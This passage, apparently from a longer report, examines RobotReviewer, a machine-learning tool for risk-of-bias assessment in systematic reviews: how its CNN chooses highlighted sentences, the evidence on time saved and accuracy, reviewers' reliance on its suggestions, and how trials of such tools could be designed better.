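RobotReviewer, the second tool, supports systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the trials on a medical question. Reviewers first judge whether flaws in each trial could have biased its results, and they quote text from the trial report to support each judgement. RobotReviewer answers four of the questions in a standard checklist from Cochrane, an organisation that produces such reviews:

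- Did the researchers assign patients to treatments at random?
- Did they conceal the upcoming assignments from the staff enrolling patients?
- Were patients and staff unaware of who received which treatment?
- Were the people who measured the results also unaware of it?

For each question, the tool rates the risk of bias as either "low" or "high or unclear" and highlights supporting sentences in the article.

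The version in the 2019 user study, *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, did contain a CNN alongside a support vector machine. According to *Automating Biomedical Evidence Synthesis* (Marshall, Kuiper and colleagues, 2017), the tool averages the probabilities from its linear model and its CNN to reach a judgement. To choose the highlights, it has each model rank all the sentences and merges the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a sentence points for its place in each list.

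Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, describe the CNN. It has two stages:

1. A CNN turns each sentence j into a vector xⱼ. A classifier trained on sentences that human reviewers had quoted estimates the probability that the sentence supports a positive judgement (pⱼ⁺) or a negative one (pⱼ⁻).
2. The network multiplies each sentence vector by the larger of these probabilities and adds up the results. A linear layer and softmax then classify the whole article from the total:

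d = Σⱼ xⱼ × max(pⱼ⁺, pⱼ⁻)

The network ranks sentences by the same probabilities, so the highlights are whole sentences that resemble the ones people quote. They do not come from tracing the prediction back through the filters.

A sentence's contribution to the logit depends on both its own weight and how well its vector matches the class weights, so a sentence with a large weight but a poor match adds little. It therefore doesn't follow from the formula that the top sentences are, by construction, the ones that most influenced the classification, as Zhang and colleagues argue.

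Many small weights can also add up. The articles in the data averaged about 300 sentences. If three sentences each had a weight of 0.9 and the other 297 each had a weight of 0.05, the three would add up to 2.7 and the rest to almost 15. The final layer is linear, so a developer could calculate each sentence's exact contribution by multiplying its weight by the match between its vector and the class weights.

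Merging the rankings weakens the connection further, because the sentence at the top of the merged list may be one that neither model ranked first. Suppose that in an article of 300 sentences, first place earns 299 points, second place 298, and so on. A sentence that both models rank second gets 596 points, while one that the CNN ranks first and the linear model ranks fifth gets 594.

The training did make the network more accurate. On the four questions, it agreed with published judgements in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 64% to 75% for a standard CNN. Two human experts agreed with each other in an estimated 78% to 85% of cases.

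### Time saved

In the user study, 41 volunteers each assessed four reports of randomised trials. For two of the reports, RobotReviewer had already filled in the judgements and marked supporting text, and the volunteers could change both. For the other two, they started with a blank form and an unmarked article in the same interface. The software chose the articles and their order at random. Two thirds of the volunteers had completed at least five systematic reviews.

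Assessments took an average of 755 seconds with suggestions and 824 without, a reduction of 69 seconds, or 8%. The study's headline figure is a 25% reduction, with a 95% interval of 8% to 38%, estimated using a statistical model of the logarithm of time. This model allows for differences between people and compares times as ratios.

In an invented example of how the two figures can differ, one reviewer takes 400 seconds with the tool and 600 without, and another takes 3,000 with it and 2,900 without. The average time falls by 3%, but the typical ratio, the geometric mean of 0.67 and 1.03, is 0.83, a 17% reduction. The ratio is a better guide to what an individual reviewer can expect, while a manager planning working hours needs the difference in average time.

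The larger figure may not hold in everyday work. *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022) reports a randomised trial among teams carrying out their own reviews in Covidence, an online review platform. For each trial report, one of two reviewers, chosen at random, received a form filled in by RobotReviewer, while the other started with a blank one. The tool saved an estimated 1.4 minutes per assessment, but the interval ranged from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost. Only seven of the 15 recruited teams finished, which left 145 trial reports.

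Comparisons in which the tool works alone show larger time savings. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, a survey of research on such tools, cites one in which RobotReviewer took 2 hours and 12 minutes for 16 trials and human reviewers took 23 hours and 40 minutes. But the humans answered seven questions per trial and RobotReviewer answered four, so the tool was 11 times as fast per trial but only about six times as fast per question. Neither figure measures how much time a person would save if they still had to check the tool's answers.

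### Accuracy and accepted suggestions

In the Covidence trial, the reviewers' own assessments were also checked for accuracy. Reviewers with suggestions were right in 88.8% of assessments and those without in 90.2%. This met the trial's test for noninferiority, which is a test of whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than the researchers are prepared to accept. The interval for the difference ran from 9.3 percentage points worse with suggestions to 6.5 points better, so a noticeable loss of accuracy remains possible. Halving that interval would take roughly four times as many trial reports, or about 580.

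The abstract does not give the model version. The version in the trial probably contained a CNN, since RobotReviewer already combined a CNN with a linear model in 2017 and the trial ran from 2018 to 2020.

As in the earlier example with 100 complaints, similar overall accuracy can hide more over-reliance. Suppose the tool's suggestions are right in 80% of cases. The observed figures would result if reviewers judged the following shares of cases correctly:

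| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 94% | 75% | 90.2% |
| With suggestions | 98% | 52% | 88.8% |

In this case, the tool would cause reviewers to make many new errors, but the total would barely change. Other splits would give the same totals, so the trial would have to report results separately for right and wrong suggestions to rule this case out.

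*Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* measured how often people kept the tool's suggestions, not the accuracy of their final judgements. Participants left 301 of the 328 suggested judgements (92%) unchanged. They kept the highlights unchanged for 202 judgements (62%), edited part of them for 113, and replaced them entirely for 13. On average, the suggested text contained 90% of the text in the participants' final highlights, and participants kept 87% of the suggested text. These percentages probably overstate the tool's performance, because reviewers who started with an unmarked article might have chosen other passages.

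The researchers regard the edits, and the 12 minutes participants still spent on each article, as evidence that participants did not simply accept the tool's suggestions. The edits show that many participants read the highlighted text, but they could tidy a quotation without questioning the judgement it supports. Participants also accepted the tool's judgements more often than two experts would be expected to agree, which may mean the suggestions influenced them. The study could have tested this by comparing the tool's judgements with those of participants who assessed the same articles without seeing its suggestions.

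Acceptance was lower when reviewers at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health used RobotReviewer in two of their own projects. In *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022) studied six reviewers and 26 trials. They describe the tool as a combination of linear models and CNNs. They had planned to include a group without the tool, but neither project leader wanted one, so they compared two ways of accessing RobotReviewer and could not measure time saved.

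Reviewers accepted 133 of 160 suggestions from RobotReviewer (83%). Of 160 individual human judgements, 130 (81%) matched the final decision that two reviewers reached after meeting to settle their differences. Jardim and colleagues conclude that the tool was as accurate as any one reviewer.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The project's reviewers were told to read the tool's suggestions before making their own judgements, so their agreement with it was not independent. The two percentages also measure different things, since one reflects whether a person kept a suggestion and the other whether a person's judgement stayed the same after discussion. Jardim and colleagues add that people chose among three ratings and the tool between two, so human judgements had more ways to be corrected.

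The more serious errors occurred in eight of the 160 comparisons, where RobotReviewer suggested a low risk of bias but the reviewers finally judged it "unclear" or "high". A reviewer who accepted such a suggestion would give a doubtful trial too much weight. Nearly half of the reviewers' corrections, 13 of 27, concerned the question about the people who measured the results, so it would have made sense to check that question first.

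### What reviewers objected to

Participants in the user study rated RobotReviewer's usability at about 77 out of 100, between "good" and "excellent" on a common interpretation of the scale. But only 56% agreed that the suggested text was helpful, and six people said that many of the highlights were irrelevant. One had trouble seeing the green colour, and another wanted to know whether the passages were in order of relevance. Some worried that reviewers would read only the marked text or become lazy.

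The Norwegian reviewers' tolerance for irrelevant highlighted text varied with their experience. Those with less than two years' experience used the highlights as a guide to where to look and did not mind if some were irrelevant, while those with about ten years' experience found irrelevant text distracting, and some expected every passage to be correct in full. Experts can probably find the relevant section quickly without help, so a tool could let each user choose how much text it marks.

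The reviewers never rejected most of RobotReviewer's four judgements on any trial, but on several trials they rejected most of a colleague's. Yet one reviewer said of the tool, "When it was wrong, it was really off", and several agreed. An absurd highlight may be easier to remember than a colleague's debatable decision. Even after seeing the results, the reviewers did not want RobotReviewer to replace one of the two people who assess each trial, because they valued the discussion between the two.

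*Comparing machine and human reviewers to evaluate the risk of bias* (2020) recommends that reviewers consult the original article when RobotReviewer's supporting quotations are not relevant. This is sensible, but it catches only errors that come with irrelevant quotations. A wrong judgement with a convincing quotation, like "not paid" in the complaint about a duplicate payment, would pass the check. To catch such errors, reviewers would also need to check some of the judgements that seem well supported against the original article.

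### The effect of the highlights

None of these trials had an advice-only condition, so none can separate the effect of the highlights from that of the prediction:

| Trial | One group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Car specifications | Warnings, highlights and the tool's interface | Excel |
| User study of RobotReviewer | Judgements filled in, text highlighted | Blank form, unmarked article |
| Norwegian institute | RobotReviewer inside other review software | RobotReviewer on its own website |
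| Covidence | Form filled in by RobotReviewer | Blank form |

Arno, Elliott and colleagues explicitly bundled the judgement with its supporting text in an earlier plan for the Covidence experiment, *The effect of incorporating RobotReviewer suggestions into risk-of-bias assessments conducted within Covidence*, under which reviewers were to receive both together. The comparison of car specifications bundles even more, because the tool's screen also differs from Excel's, although Winkler and Vogelsang matched the colours and font sizes as closely as they could.

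The highlights could account for most of RobotReviewer's time saving without improving any judgement, because reviewers have to record supporting quotations anyway and the highlighted sentences supply them. A clerk who only has to label a complaint as urgent or routine would not save time this way, and would have the highlights to read as well. In the study of tutors, adding highlights to the label nearly doubled the time per case.

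A better trial of RobotReviewer would add a fourth group to the three basic groups described earlier. This group would see only the highlighted text, to test a simpler tool that finds relevant sentences and leaves the judgement to the reviewer. If this group were as fast and accurate as the group that saw both the judgement and the text, developers could remove the suggested judgement so that reviewers wouldn't risk accepting a wrong one.

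The trial should also compare the highlights with sentences found by a simple search for words such as "randomised" and "blinded". This would be fairer than a comparison with random sentences, which reviewers would easily recognise as irrelevant in a long medical article. If reviewers did just as well with the sentences found by search, the benefit would come from finding the right part of the article, which does not require an explanation of the model.

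### From highlighted sentences to language models

RobotReviewer's task has since become less typical of review practice. Cochrane has revised its checklist, and in 2022 Jardim and colleagues noted that the tool did not yet support the new version. *ROBoto2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform based on large language models for the revised checklist. The platform retrieves passages from the article and includes them in the prompt, and a person reviews the output.

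Separating advice from explanation matters at least as much for such tools. A language model can write out a reason for its answer, and in the study of tutors, written reasons increased over-reliance, while highlights did not significantly increase it. A written reason can also misstate the article, whereas a highlighted sentence is certain to come from it. Showing the passages retrieved for the prompt beside the answer lets a reviewer check the facts, but does not prove that the model used those passages.
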